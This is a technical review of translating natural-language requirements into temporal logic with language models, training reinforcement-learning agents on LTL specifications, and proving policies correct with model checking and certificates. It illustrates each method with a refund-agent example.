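*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations on one benchmark have the right meaning. These figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs, not into temporal logic. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

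The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples or extra training. The higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that Zuo and colleagues trained further on their own data. Both models date from 2024. Many of the errors came from one specific mistake, declaring object types in domains that don't use them. For LTL, Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but they give no comparable figure for how often the formulas have the intended meaning.

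Newer models do much better on LTL. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) took 15 requirements from real software documents, asked six models to translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.

| Model | Average share of correct formulas | Requirements with at least one correct formula in five |
|---|---|---|
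| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so current accuracy is probably higher. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the sample is so small that a single requirement accounts for almost seven percentage points of accuracy.

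Long requirements were not necessarily the hardest. All six models were correct every time on a long requirement that describes repeated attempts to set up a connection until one of several things happens, which maps directly onto the "until" operator. The models did worst on a short rule that permits manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of their formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong answer required override to be available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when one did. Similarly, a model might translate "the agent may pay except during an audit" into a formula that does not forbid payments during an audit.

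Other tests give far lower figures. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got 8.3% right without examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 15.4% with five. These are older models, but the task was also different. The formulas had to use proposition names supplied with each requirement, and the most common failure was using other names or inventing new ones. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models choose their own propositions. The stricter test is closer to practice, because a formula for a real agent has to use the names the agent's labelling function produces.

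Danso and colleagues also tried 56 security requirements without supplying names, and the main source of error was the scope of the temporal operators. For Q1, such an error could turn G(r → F p) into (G r) → F p, which requires a payment only if a request arrives at every step.

### What a consistency check catches

That a specification can be satisfied is weak evidence that it is correct. In Planetarium, 94.4% of the planning problems GPT-4o wrote had a solution, which is the counterpart of having a witness, but only 24.8% described the right task. About three in four of the solvable problems were therefore wrong.

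A contradiction is more informative, but it can have two different causes. *LTLGuard* received three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. It translated them correctly as

G(request → F granted) ∧ G ¬granted ∧ F request

This has the same form as the payment freeze, and BLACK reported a contradiction. When the middle sentence was "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request instead of G ¬granted. BLACK again reported a contradiction, but this time the mistranslation caused it.

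| Wording of the middle sentence | Translation | Minimal core |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted" | G ¬granted | all three formulas |
| "no request shall be granted" | G ¬request | G ¬request and F request |

An engineer can tell the two cases apart by reading the original wording of the requirements in the core. If the core consists of "No request shall be granted" and "some request will be made", at least one of the formulas must be wrong, because the two sentences do not contradict each other.

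Mistranslation can also hide a real contradiction. In an example containing "requests are never granted", one version of *LTLGuard* translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". A trace then has to satisfy only one of them, so the check misses the conflict. A program can prevent this error by joining the formulas itself.

Whether the check catches a wrong formula depends on the other requirements. In some tests, *LTLGuard*'s models translated "every message is eventually delivered" as G F delivered and "no message is left undelivered" as G delivered. The table shows what would happen if a model made these mistakes, or the two discussed earlier, when translating Q1.

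| Formula written for Q1 | Compatible with Q2 to Q4? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| G F p | no | there is always another payment to come |
| G p | no | a payment at every step |
| r → F p | yes | a payment if the first step contains a request |
| (G r) → F p | yes | a payment if every step contains a request |

The check catches G F p and G p only because Q3 and Q4 require payments to stop. If the help desk never closed cases, both would pass. The check cannot catch the other two formulas, because a run can satisfy them together with all the other requirements. A witness that contains a request doesn't reveal the problem either, because the run {r},{a},{p},{c} satisfies both.

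Sending the core back to the model may let it correct a contradiction that the translation caused. The risk is that if the requirements themselves conflict, the model can remove the contradiction only by changing what somebody asked for.

### Keeping a translation within given rules

Sometimes a company already has safety rules in LTL and wants each new task to respect them. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Tian and Zhong, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a system for this. GPT-4 translates a driving instruction into a formula, and a second prompt matches its propositions to those in the safety rule. The system then checks whether every behavior the formula allows also satisfies the rule. If not, the model receives an explanation of the counterexample and rewrites the formula, for up to 25 rounds.

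Li and colleagues tested the system on 50 instructions generated by a language model. At first, 98% of the formulas failed the inclusion test. None of the final formulas did, because the system returns only formulas that pass. It returned a formula for 36 of the 50 instructions. Some of the others failed because the tools crashed, and some because no formula could express the task and satisfy the rule. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the final formulas consistent with the original instructions. Some of the inconsistencies arose because the system had added or changed steps to satisfy the rule.

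A task can fail the inclusion test without being dangerous. The task F p fails the test for Q2 because an agent could satisfy F p by paying without approval. But F p ∧ Q2 passes, as does any task combined with the rule it must respect. A program can therefore add the rule to the task, without a model rewriting anything, and then check that the combination has a witness. This check is essential because a contradiction passes every inclusion test, since no trace can satisfy it and break the rule if no trace satisfies it at all.

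The rule in this experiment also shows how a formula can go wrong. As printed, it has the form

G(condition on turns) → G(drive straight for 1 km ∧ arrive at the destination)

A parked car makes no turns, so it meets the condition on turns. The rule then requires it to drive a straight kilometre and arrive at every step, so it breaks the rule. But a car that violates the condition on turns even once satisfies the rule for the whole run. The rule is consistent and the system enforced it correctly, but it is hard to believe anyone intended it.

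### Letting a person choose between runs

Only a person can decide which reading is right, and judging a formula can be as hard as writing one. *nl2spec* makes judging easier by showing which part of the sentence produced each part of the formula, so the user can correct one piece at a time. With OpenAI's Codex model, these corrections raised accuracy on the 36 hard sentences from 44.4% to 86.1%.

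Another approach is to show a distinguishing trace, a run that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. For candidates φ and ψ, a solver looks for a trace that satisfies

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

The user then only has to say whether that run should be allowed. *The Power of Reframing Using LLMs in Synthesizing RV Monitors* (2025) applies the same idea to monitoring programs. It searches for runs on which alternative programs give different results, then describes the alternatives in words.

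If each answer eliminates only one candidate, choosing among n candidates can take n − 1 questions. Mendoza and colleagues instead look for traces that about half the candidates accept, which reduces the number of questions to roughly log₂ n. For the four readings of "every request is followed by a grant", two questions are enough. Only the two formulas with F accept the trace {r},{ },{g}, so the first answer leaves two candidates. The trace {r,g} then separates whichever pair remains.

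Mendoza and colleagues also generate traces for parts of a requirement, so the user has fewer propositions to consider at once. On five sets of real requirements, they report 1.57 times the translation accuracy of earlier methods. For requirements with more than ten candidates, the user's effort fell by a factor of 2.5 on average.

The coding tool Kiro prompts the user for clarification when its translations of a requirement disagree. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates each requirement several times into SMT-LIB, a standard input language for logic solvers, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few meanings dominate, the user gets a question with two options. If the translations differ too widely, Kiro prompts the user for a clearer requirement.

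But agreement does not prove that a translation is right. On the rule about manual override, four of Newcomb and Ochoa's six models never produced a correct formula in five attempts. Distinguishing traces can narrow down such a set of candidates but cannot add the correct formula. Kiro therefore also shows users examples of allowed or forbidden behaviour that a language model rates as surprising. For the formula r → F p, a good example would be the run in which a customer asks for a refund at the second step and the agent closes the case without paying.

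## Training agents on temporal specifications

Once the requirements are settled, an agent has to learn to meet them, often in an environment that nobody can describe exactly. The usual model is again a Markov decision process (MDP), in which P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy chooses each action based on what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know P. It gets a reward for each transition and adjusts its policy to increase the expected total. This total is usually discounted, so a reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1.

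### Why the agent needs the automaton's state

Suppose the refund agent's state is only what its screen shows, which is an open case with a "Pay" button both before and after the supervisor's approval. Q2 (no payment before the first approval) forbids pressing the button before approval and allows it afterwards, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action must be the same both times. Even a reward that distinguished the two situations would not be enough, because a policy that depends only on the screen cannot behave differently in them.

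Both problems disappear if we add the state of the Q2 automaton to what the agent observes. This gives the product of the MDP and the automaton, whose states are pairs such as (open case, waiting) and (open case, approved). At each step the environment moves, the labelling function determines which propositions are now true, and the automaton updates its state based on them. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a program can simulate this product without knowing P, because it only has to run the environment for one step and then update the automaton. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore work on the product without modification.

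A reward machine is an automaton in which each state has a rule that assigns a reward to the next transition. For Q1 and Q2, we can use the five-state product from the section on intersection. The machine gives +1 for a payment in "owed, approved", −1 for entering "broken" and 0 otherwise. A payment in "nothing owed, approved" therefore gets no reward, so the agent cannot collect rewards by paying the same customer repeatedly, although Q2 would allow the repeated payments.

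### When discounting favours the wrong policy

The policy with the highest discounted reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the goal is F a (approval eventually comes), with a reward of 1 on approval and γ = 0.99. The agent can send the case to an automatic reviewer, which approves it immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise rejects it permanently. The agent can instead wait for a supervisor, who approves it with probability 0.01 at each step and never rejects it.

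| Choice | Probability of approval | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Supervisor | 1 | 0.50 |

Raising γ to 0.999 makes the supervisor the better choice, with a reward of 0.91. But if the supervisor approves only once in a thousand steps on average, the reward falls back to 0.50. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine avoids this problem for every P, even if its rewards can depend on the whole history.

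Averaging rewards over an endless run solves the problem for F a. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after approval, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of approval. Averaging doesn't work for G F s (status reports never stop). If the machine rewards each report, an agent that reports every thousandth step satisfies the formula but gets a much lower average than one that reports at every step. Alur and colleagues show that no single machine that reads only labels works for G F s in every MDP.

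For general LTL formulas, the usual method rewards each visit to an accepting state of a limit-deterministic automaton and treats the automaton's jumps as extra actions. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, note that this kind of conversion is impossible for Rabin automata and impractical for parity automata. A plain discounted count of visits favours frequent visits. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, choose the rewards and discount factors so that the policy with the highest total reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. But *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that methods of this family have extra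 parameters and match the original formula only in a limit the parameters never reach.

### What a finite number of trials cannot guarantee

Better rewards cannot remove a more basic limit on learning. A common standard for learning algorithms is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). We choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability α, and the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − α, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials it needs is allowed to depend on ε, α and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

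Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most LTL formulas, no algorithm meets this standard. Their argument uses two small environments that the agent cannot tell apart. In the refund setting, a case starts as "pending" and the agent has two buttons. Pressing either button leaves the case pending with probability 1 − p. In the first environment, with probability p, button 1 leads to permanent approval and button 2 to permanent refusal. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped.

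The goal is F a. An agent that knows the right button can keep pressing it and will get approval with probability 1. An agent that always presses the wrong one never will. But if every trial so far has left the case pending, the agent has learned nothing about which button is right and can only guess. This happens with probability at least (1 − p)^N after N trials, so in at least one of the environments the algorithm fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. Keeping this below α requires

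N ≥ log(2α) / log(1 − p)

For α = 0.1, this means at least 161 trials if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p is unknown, no fixed number of trials is enough. The result holds even if the learner can try any action from any state, as in a simulator.

The result applies to every formula that is not finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. None of Q1 to Q4 is finitary over infinite traces, because after any number of empty steps an unpaid request can still break Q1, an unapproved payment can break Q2, a payment after closure can break Q3, and a closure can fulfil Q4. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a repeating trace of this kind, where a later event can change whether the trace satisfies the formula. They use it to build a similar pair of environments for each formula.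 Alur and colleagues independently proved that the guarantee is impossible for safety and reachability specifications.

Learning can still succeed in practice despite the theorem. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on their pair of environments, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy approached 1 with enough trials. But the number of trials needed grew steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, and someone who doesn't know p cannot tell when to stop.

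There are several ways to get a guarantee back:

- **Set a deadline.** If approval must come within ten steps and p is 0.0001, even the right button succeeds only about 0.1% of the time, so a wrong guess costs almost nothing. Switching from LTL to LTLf is not enough, because a finite run can still be arbitrarily long. The run needs a fixed maximum length.
- **Discount the future.** *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) presents a PAC algorithm for a version of LTL in which later events count for less. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, eventual approval is worth only about 0.01, so again a wrong guess costs little.
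- **Assume something about the environment.** If we know that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, we can calculate how many trials are enough. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier algorithms that rely on this minimum or on knowing which transitions are possible.
- **Accept whatever accuracy the data allow.** Some algorithms return a policy together with the ε they can guarantee for it. In the worst case ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

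A deadline is the most natural choice for the refund agent, because customers care how long they wait. The guarantee becomes possible only because very slow success now counts as failure, and the right button is no easier to find than before.

### Policies that accept a new goal at run time

These methods all assume one fixed formula, so changing a rule means training the agent again. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input and can follow formulas that were not used in training. This requires a way to turn any formula or automaton into a list of numbers that a neural network can process.

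*Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) represents a goal as a set of DFAs that must all accept. A graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, converts the DFAs into a vector of 32 numbers. The policy takes this vector and its observation of the environment as input. After each step, the program moves every DFA to its next state and minimises it, so the new vector describes only what remains to be done. The program never builds the product of the DFAs, so 20 requirements with three states each need only 60 states in total.

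There are infinitely many DFAs, so the choice of training examples matters. Each move through a DFA is a "reach-avoid" problem, in which the agent must bring about one event while avoiding others. Yalcinkaya and colleagues generate chains of these problems, change some transitions at random, and train the graph network on the resulting DFAs in an artificial environment where the agent can pick the next event directly. They then freeze this network and train the policy in the real environment.

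One test environment was Letterworld, a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. Policies with the frozen network satisfied more than 95% of randomly drawn goals, while policies without the earlier training barely learned. A policy trained only on one-stage tasks, up to five at once, still satisfied about 90% of goals drawn from the full range. Success dropped most on long combinations of reach-avoid tasks. Some test tasks depended on whether an event had occurred an even number of times, a condition LTLf cannot express.

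These policies are trained to reach an accepting state, and the run ends when they do. The automaton for Q2 starts in an accepting state, so Q2 alone would count as achieved immediately. We have to combine it with a task that ends, for example by requiring the agent to close the case without having paid before approval.

The graph network could still give two different goals the same vector, in which case no policy could tell them apart. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by training the network so that the distance between two vectors matches the distance between the tasks. For automata D and E, this distance is

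d(D, E) = max over events σ of |R(D, σ) − R(E, σ)| + γ · d(D_σ, E_σ)

Here R is 1 if the event completes the task, −1 if it makes the task impossible and 0 otherwise, and D_σ is what remains of D after σ. The distance is zero only if both DFAs give the same rewards for every sequence of events, and so describe the same task. If training finds the best possible solution, two DFAs get the same vector exactly when they describe the same task. A policy that is given the vectors can then do as well as one that is given the DFAs.

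The proof assumes that the DFAs have a limited number of states, that the network is large enough to separate them and that training reaches the optimum, which the algorithm does not guarantee. In tests with sampled DFAs of up to 20 states, twice the size used in training, no two different tasks got the same vector. The paper also proves that the discounted learning problem is PAC-learnable, with a bound that is polynomial in the number of possible DFAs. With 12 events and ten states, two of them final, there are 10⁹⁶ ways to fill in the transitions, although many describe the same task. The bound therefore gives little indication of how much training a real agent needs.

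Two other methods, DeepLTL and StructLTL, start from limit-deterministic automata, so they can also handle goals that never end. StructLTL, from the 2026 version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, searches the automaton for paths that lead to an accepting cycle. It describes each step of a path with two short formulas, one for what to bring about and one for what to avoid. For example, if the labels {a}, {a,r}, {a,p} and {a,r,p} all lead to the next state, the formula is a ∧ ¬c. The policy can then combine what it has learned separately about a and c. In a simulated warehouse, where many propositions can be true together, StructLTL was trained on combinations of at most two conditions and tested on six tasks with three. It succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, compared with 4% to 78% for DeepLTL, which lists whole labels instead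 of using formulas.

Searching the whole of a large automaton is slow. Abate and colleagues' system, SemLTL, avoids the search by using formula progression to label each state and building a state only when the agent reaches it. It turns the labels into numbers using trueness, the share of truth assignments that make the whole formula true when each temporal subformula is treated as an independent variable. F a ∧ F c has a trueness of 1/4. After an approval, only F c remains, with a trueness of 1/2, and this increase gives the policy a signal that approval is progress.

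The table gives success rates on four families of tasks in Letterworld. LTL2Action, an earlier system, reads the syntax tree of the remaining formula.

| Task family | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Sequences with things to avoid at each stage | 233 | 57% | no action within 600 s | 99% |
| Rules for reacting to events | 300 | 74% | no action within 600 s | 100% |
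| Sequences with one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | no action within 600 s | 91% |

SemLTL's advantage is mainly its scalability. On the largest automata, it built only about seven states per run. In a harder environment, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones, DeepLTL did slightly better on one family of tasks it could finish, with a success rate of 98% against SemLTL's 93%. SemLTL's success rate there fell to 79% on sequences with one thing to avoid throughout.

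All these systems still depend on correct labels: if the labels report an approval that never happened, the policy will pay without approval.

### A contradictory goal looks like any other

A goal-conditioned policy will start acting even when its input is a contradiction. The formula F p ∧ G ¬p requires a payment and forbids all payments, yet SemLTL gives it a trueness of 1/4, the same as the satisfiable formula F a ∧ F c. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using a formula of the same form. The DFA method also fails to detect contradictions. Minimising the product of contradictory DFAs would leave a single rejecting state, but the method never builds the product, in order to save computation.

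Yalcinkaya and colleagues give a reward of +1 for success, −1 for an irreparable violation and 0 for running out of time. For F p ∧ G ¬p, the highest possible reward is 0, which the agent gets by never paying. Training therefore favours the payment freeze over the duty to pay, although nobody chose that priority. The success rate of zero doesn't reveal the conflict, because it would also be zero if the goal were possible and the agent had trained too little.

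The conflict check has to come before training or deployment. It returns either a witness or an unsatisfiable core, whereas a failed policy doesn't show why it failed. StructLTL and DeepLTL already do part of this check, since their search for an accepting path finds nothing if the goal is a contradiction. Engineers only need to make the program report that result instead of treating it as an ordinary failure.

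### Why policies for separate stages can fail in sequence

A witness shows that a goal is logically possible, but a bad first move may still make it impossible in the agent's environment. This is a particular risk when a program splits a goal into stages and runs a separate policy for each. The first policy learns only to complete its own stage, so it may end in a state from which the next stage cannot succeed.

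Abate and colleagues built a small example with two rooms, each at the end of a one-way conveyor belt. Both rooms contain a parcel, but one also contains a hammer and the other a wrench. The agent must fetch a parcel and then one of the tools. The first stage is "get a parcel" whichever tool comes next, so a policy given only this stage has no information about which room to choose, and it can succeed at most half the time if both goals are equally common. SemLTL also reached only 50% without the features that describe later stages, but it learned the best policy with them.

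The refund agent could fail the same way. Suppose one supervisor answers quickly but can approve only small refunds. A policy trained only to get approval will learn to ask that supervisor, and the payment stage will then fail for large refunds. This happens even though "get approval, then pay" is logically consistent and the approval and payment policies both do well in separate tests.

The StructLTL experiments measured the effect in an environment where coloured zones represent the propositions. When the agent enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear for the rest of the run. GenZ-LTL handles one stage at a time, while the other two systems in the table read the whole plan.

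| Method | Success on five ordinary tasks | Success on three tasks that require planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 92–100% | 49–65% |
| DeepLTL | 85–96% | 78–89% |
| StructLTL | 93–99% | 92–94% |

GenZ-LTL is as reliable as StructLTL on the ordinary tasks and usually finishes them in fewer steps, helped by a hand-designed simplification of its sensor readings. Its success rate drops only when an early choice affects a later stage. Separate policies for each stage are therefore reasonable when the agent can undo its mistakes, as in a building where every door stays open, but otherwise the policy for the first stage has to account for the later ones.

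### What success at long sequences implies

To take later stages into account, an agent needs some information about what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is good at long sequences of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that a program can recover them from the agent's policy alone.

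The theorem uses goals with up to n successive sub-goals, and also choices between such sequences, where completing either is enough. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible, where f is its failure rate. If P is the true probability of a transition, the program's estimate differs from it by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The program finds the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often a supervisor approves a request. We could ask the agent to make 100 requests and get either at most 30 approvals or more than 30, with a different first action for each option. A competent agent will choose the more likely option. By varying the threshold of 30 and noting where the choice switches, we can estimate the probability of approval without asking the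 agent to report it.

For P = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.11 with 51 sub-goals and 0.03 with 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives an error of at most 0.1 with 501 sub-goals. For rare events, the maximum error is much larger relative to P. If P is 0.001, it is about 0.002 with 501 sub-goals and f = 0.1, which is twice P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning about rare transitions, such as those in Yang and colleagues' construction.

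If the agent only pursues outcomes of its next action, it can choose the action most likely to produce an outcome without knowing how likely that outcome is. Its policy therefore need not contain any information about outcome probabilities.

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the environment. It must have finitely many states, the agent must observe all of them, and the probabilities must not change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other, which excludes one-way conveyor belts and, for the refund agent, permanent refusals. The competence requirement matters less than the theorem suggests. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals of every length, which makes the theorem's bound useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly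 in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts for agents that meet its assumptions.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The paper suggests applying the method to the LTL-conditioned policies described above, to help find out why they misbehave. An engineer could compare the recovered probabilities with the company's records. If the policy implies that the supervisor approves 80% of requests and the records show 30%, the agent has probably learned from unrepresentative cases.

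## Proving that a learned policy meets its specification

Testing can reveal that a trained policy breaks a rule, but passing every test does not show that it never will. A proof can cover all runs at once. It needs a formula, a policy and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building safe AI systems on proofs of this kind. The reasoning has three premises:

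1. The world model includes everything in reality that could affect whether the agent meets its specification.
2. The specification captures what people want from the agent.
3. The proof shows that the policy about to be deployed satisfies the specification in the world model.

If the world model and the proof are right, the deployed agent will satisfy the formula. Whether that is good enough depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a probabilistic guarantee, in the form of a proven upper limit on the chance of a violation.

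The proof must cover the exact policy that will run. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, but its mistakes did not affect the outcome, and it met the requirement with probability 1. Further edits raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A high score on individual decisions is therefore a poor guide to whether whole runs meet the specification, and any change to the weights requires a new proof.

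### Calculating the probability for one policy

Once we fix the policy, the agent has no choices left, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. Suppose a trained refund agent handles cases that can be in one of four states. A case becomes "overdue" when the customer complains about the delay.

| State | What the policy does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
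| waiting (start) | asks the supervisor | approved (0.6), waiting (0.3) or overdue (0.1) |
| approved | pays | paid |
| overdue | pays | paid |
| paid | nothing | paid |

The chain alone doesn't show whether the agent obeyed Q2 (no payment before the first approval), because both routes end in "paid". Its product with the Q2 automaton splits "paid" into two states, (paid, approved) and (paid, broken). Let x be the probability of reaching (paid, approved) from the start. One step leads to approval with probability 0.6, back to the start with probability 0.3 and to a certain violation with probability 0.1, so

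x = 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · x + 0.1 · 0

This gives x = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The policy breaks Q2 in one case in seven.

A probabilistic model checker solves one such equation for each state. For goals about infinite runs, it uses a deterministic automaton and calculates the probability that a run of the product settles in a group of states that meets the automaton's acceptance condition.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this for neural networks. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds only the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm, an existing model checker. The tool uses only the network's actions, so the network's size and design don't matter. Users write requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which attaches a probability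 to a temporal condition. For example, P≥0.99(¬collision U goal) requires the agent to reach its goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99. Storm can check a condition with a single "until" on the chain without a separate automaton.

The largest tests used a grid in which the agent had to avoid two moving obstacles. The requirement concerned the expected time to a collision.

| Grid | States in the full MDP | States in the chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
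|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

Fixing the policy hardly reduces the number of states here, but it cuts the transitions in the smallest grid from 119 million to 29 million. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could still check the Markov chain left after fixing the policy. The tests ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. A larger machine would get further, but not by much, because the chain has one state for every placement of the agent and the two obstacles. A third obstacle on the 11 × 11 grid would multiply the number of states by 121, to more than 214 million.

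Language models make the queries much slower. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, describe each state in words to a small open model and read an action from its answer. The largest chain they completed had 691 states and took 678 seconds. One reasoning model needed more than four hours for a chain of 17 states, and on a larger task it exceeded the five-hour limit.

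They also had to fix the random seeds and show the model only the current state. An agent that calls tools usually reads the whole conversation so far, so each conversation would count as a separate state. This may be why Dantas and colleagues found no study in their review that applies PCTL model checking to the plans of language-model agents, and they suggest estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs instead. That is feasible, but the result would describe only the recorded behaviour, which could lack rare actions.

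### Grouping continuous states into cells

A program can list every state only if there are finitely many, but quantities such as a robot's position vary continuously. One remedy is to divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as a single state. The probability of moving from one cell to another then depends on where in the cell the system is, so the program calculates lower and upper bounds on it. The result is an interval Markov chain, or an interval MDP if some choices remain open. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes MOSAIC, a tool that builds such models for neural controllers and checks them with the model checker PRISM.

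Suppose the supervisor's response depends on the size of the refund, and one cell covers all amounts from 100 to 200 euros. At each step, the supervisor approves the refund with probability u between 0.5 and 0.7, the case becomes overdue with probability v between 0.05 and 0.2, and otherwise nothing changes. By the same calculation as before, the policy obeys Q2 with probability u/(u + v).

| | u | v | Probability of obeying Q2 |
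|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Best case | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The true probability lies between these limits for every amount in the cell. The policy passes if the company requires a probability of at least 0.7 and fails if it requires at least 0.95. If the company requires at least 0.8, the limits don't show whether the policy passes, so the program has to split the cell into smaller ones and try again. The limits may be wider than necessary, because there may be no single amount for which approval is least likely and complaints are most likely.

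If the policy acts differently in different parts of a cell, the program has to allow all of those actions. Gross, Jansen and colleagues do this for a taxi with an imprecise fuel gauge. If the gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the model allows any action that the policy would take at one of the three, and Storm returns a best-case and a worst-case probability.

The difficulty is the number of cells. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. Abate (2025) writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that current algorithms either produce small models slowly or large ones quickly. For systems that change in continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) cites a recent method that checks whether a fixed controller reaches a target, avoids danger and then stays in place. The method's examples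 have only two dimensions.

### Training a certificate

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number changes in the required way at every possible step, the specification holds. A verifier can therefore check single steps instead of searching through whole runs.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to LTL. As in ordinary model checking, they run the system alongside a Büchi automaton for the negated formula, which accepts only violations. They look for a ranking function V that never increases and strictly decreases at every step from an accepting state. V cannot decrease forever, so the automaton can visit accepting states only finitely often. It therefore accepts no run of the system, which means the system satisfies the formula.

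Q1, for example, requires a payment after every request. The automaton for its negation guesses that a request will go unpaid, then stays in an accepting state until a payment comes. If the agent always pays within three steps of a request, V can be 3 before the guess and, after it, the number of steps left until payment. Each step without a payment after the guess then lowers V by one, and V can't fall below zero, so no request goes unpaid forever.

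For a large system nobody can write V by hand, so Giacobbe and colleagues train it:

1. Run the system and the automaton at random and record pairs of consecutive states.
2. Train a neural network until its output follows both rules on every recorded pair.
3. Have a solver search all possible steps, recorded or not, for one that breaks a rule.
4. If the solver finds such a step, train again with it. If none exists, the proof is complete.

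A badly trained network can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the solver checks the result. On 194 hardware problems, with any time limit below five hours, the method completed on average 60% more tasks than the academic tool ABC and 11% more than the leading commercial one. The systems were circuit designs and the neural network was the certificate, so no learned policy was involved.

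In a random environment, a step may raise the number by chance, so the rule has to limit its average change. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. To limit the probability of a violation, we can look for a supermartingale B, a function that is never negative and is at least 1 once a violation has occurred. The value of B at the start is then an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching a violation.

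For the four-state refund case, let B be 0 after approval, 1 in "overdue" and after a violation, and 1/7 at the start. The expected value after one step from the start is

0.6 · 0 + 0.3 · 1/7 + 0.1 · 1 = 1/7

so B does not rise on average, and it proves that the policy breaks Q2 with probability at most 1/7. A starting value of 0.2 would also work, because the expected value after one step is 0.16. This proves only a limit of 20%, but it shows why certificates can be easier to find than exact answers.

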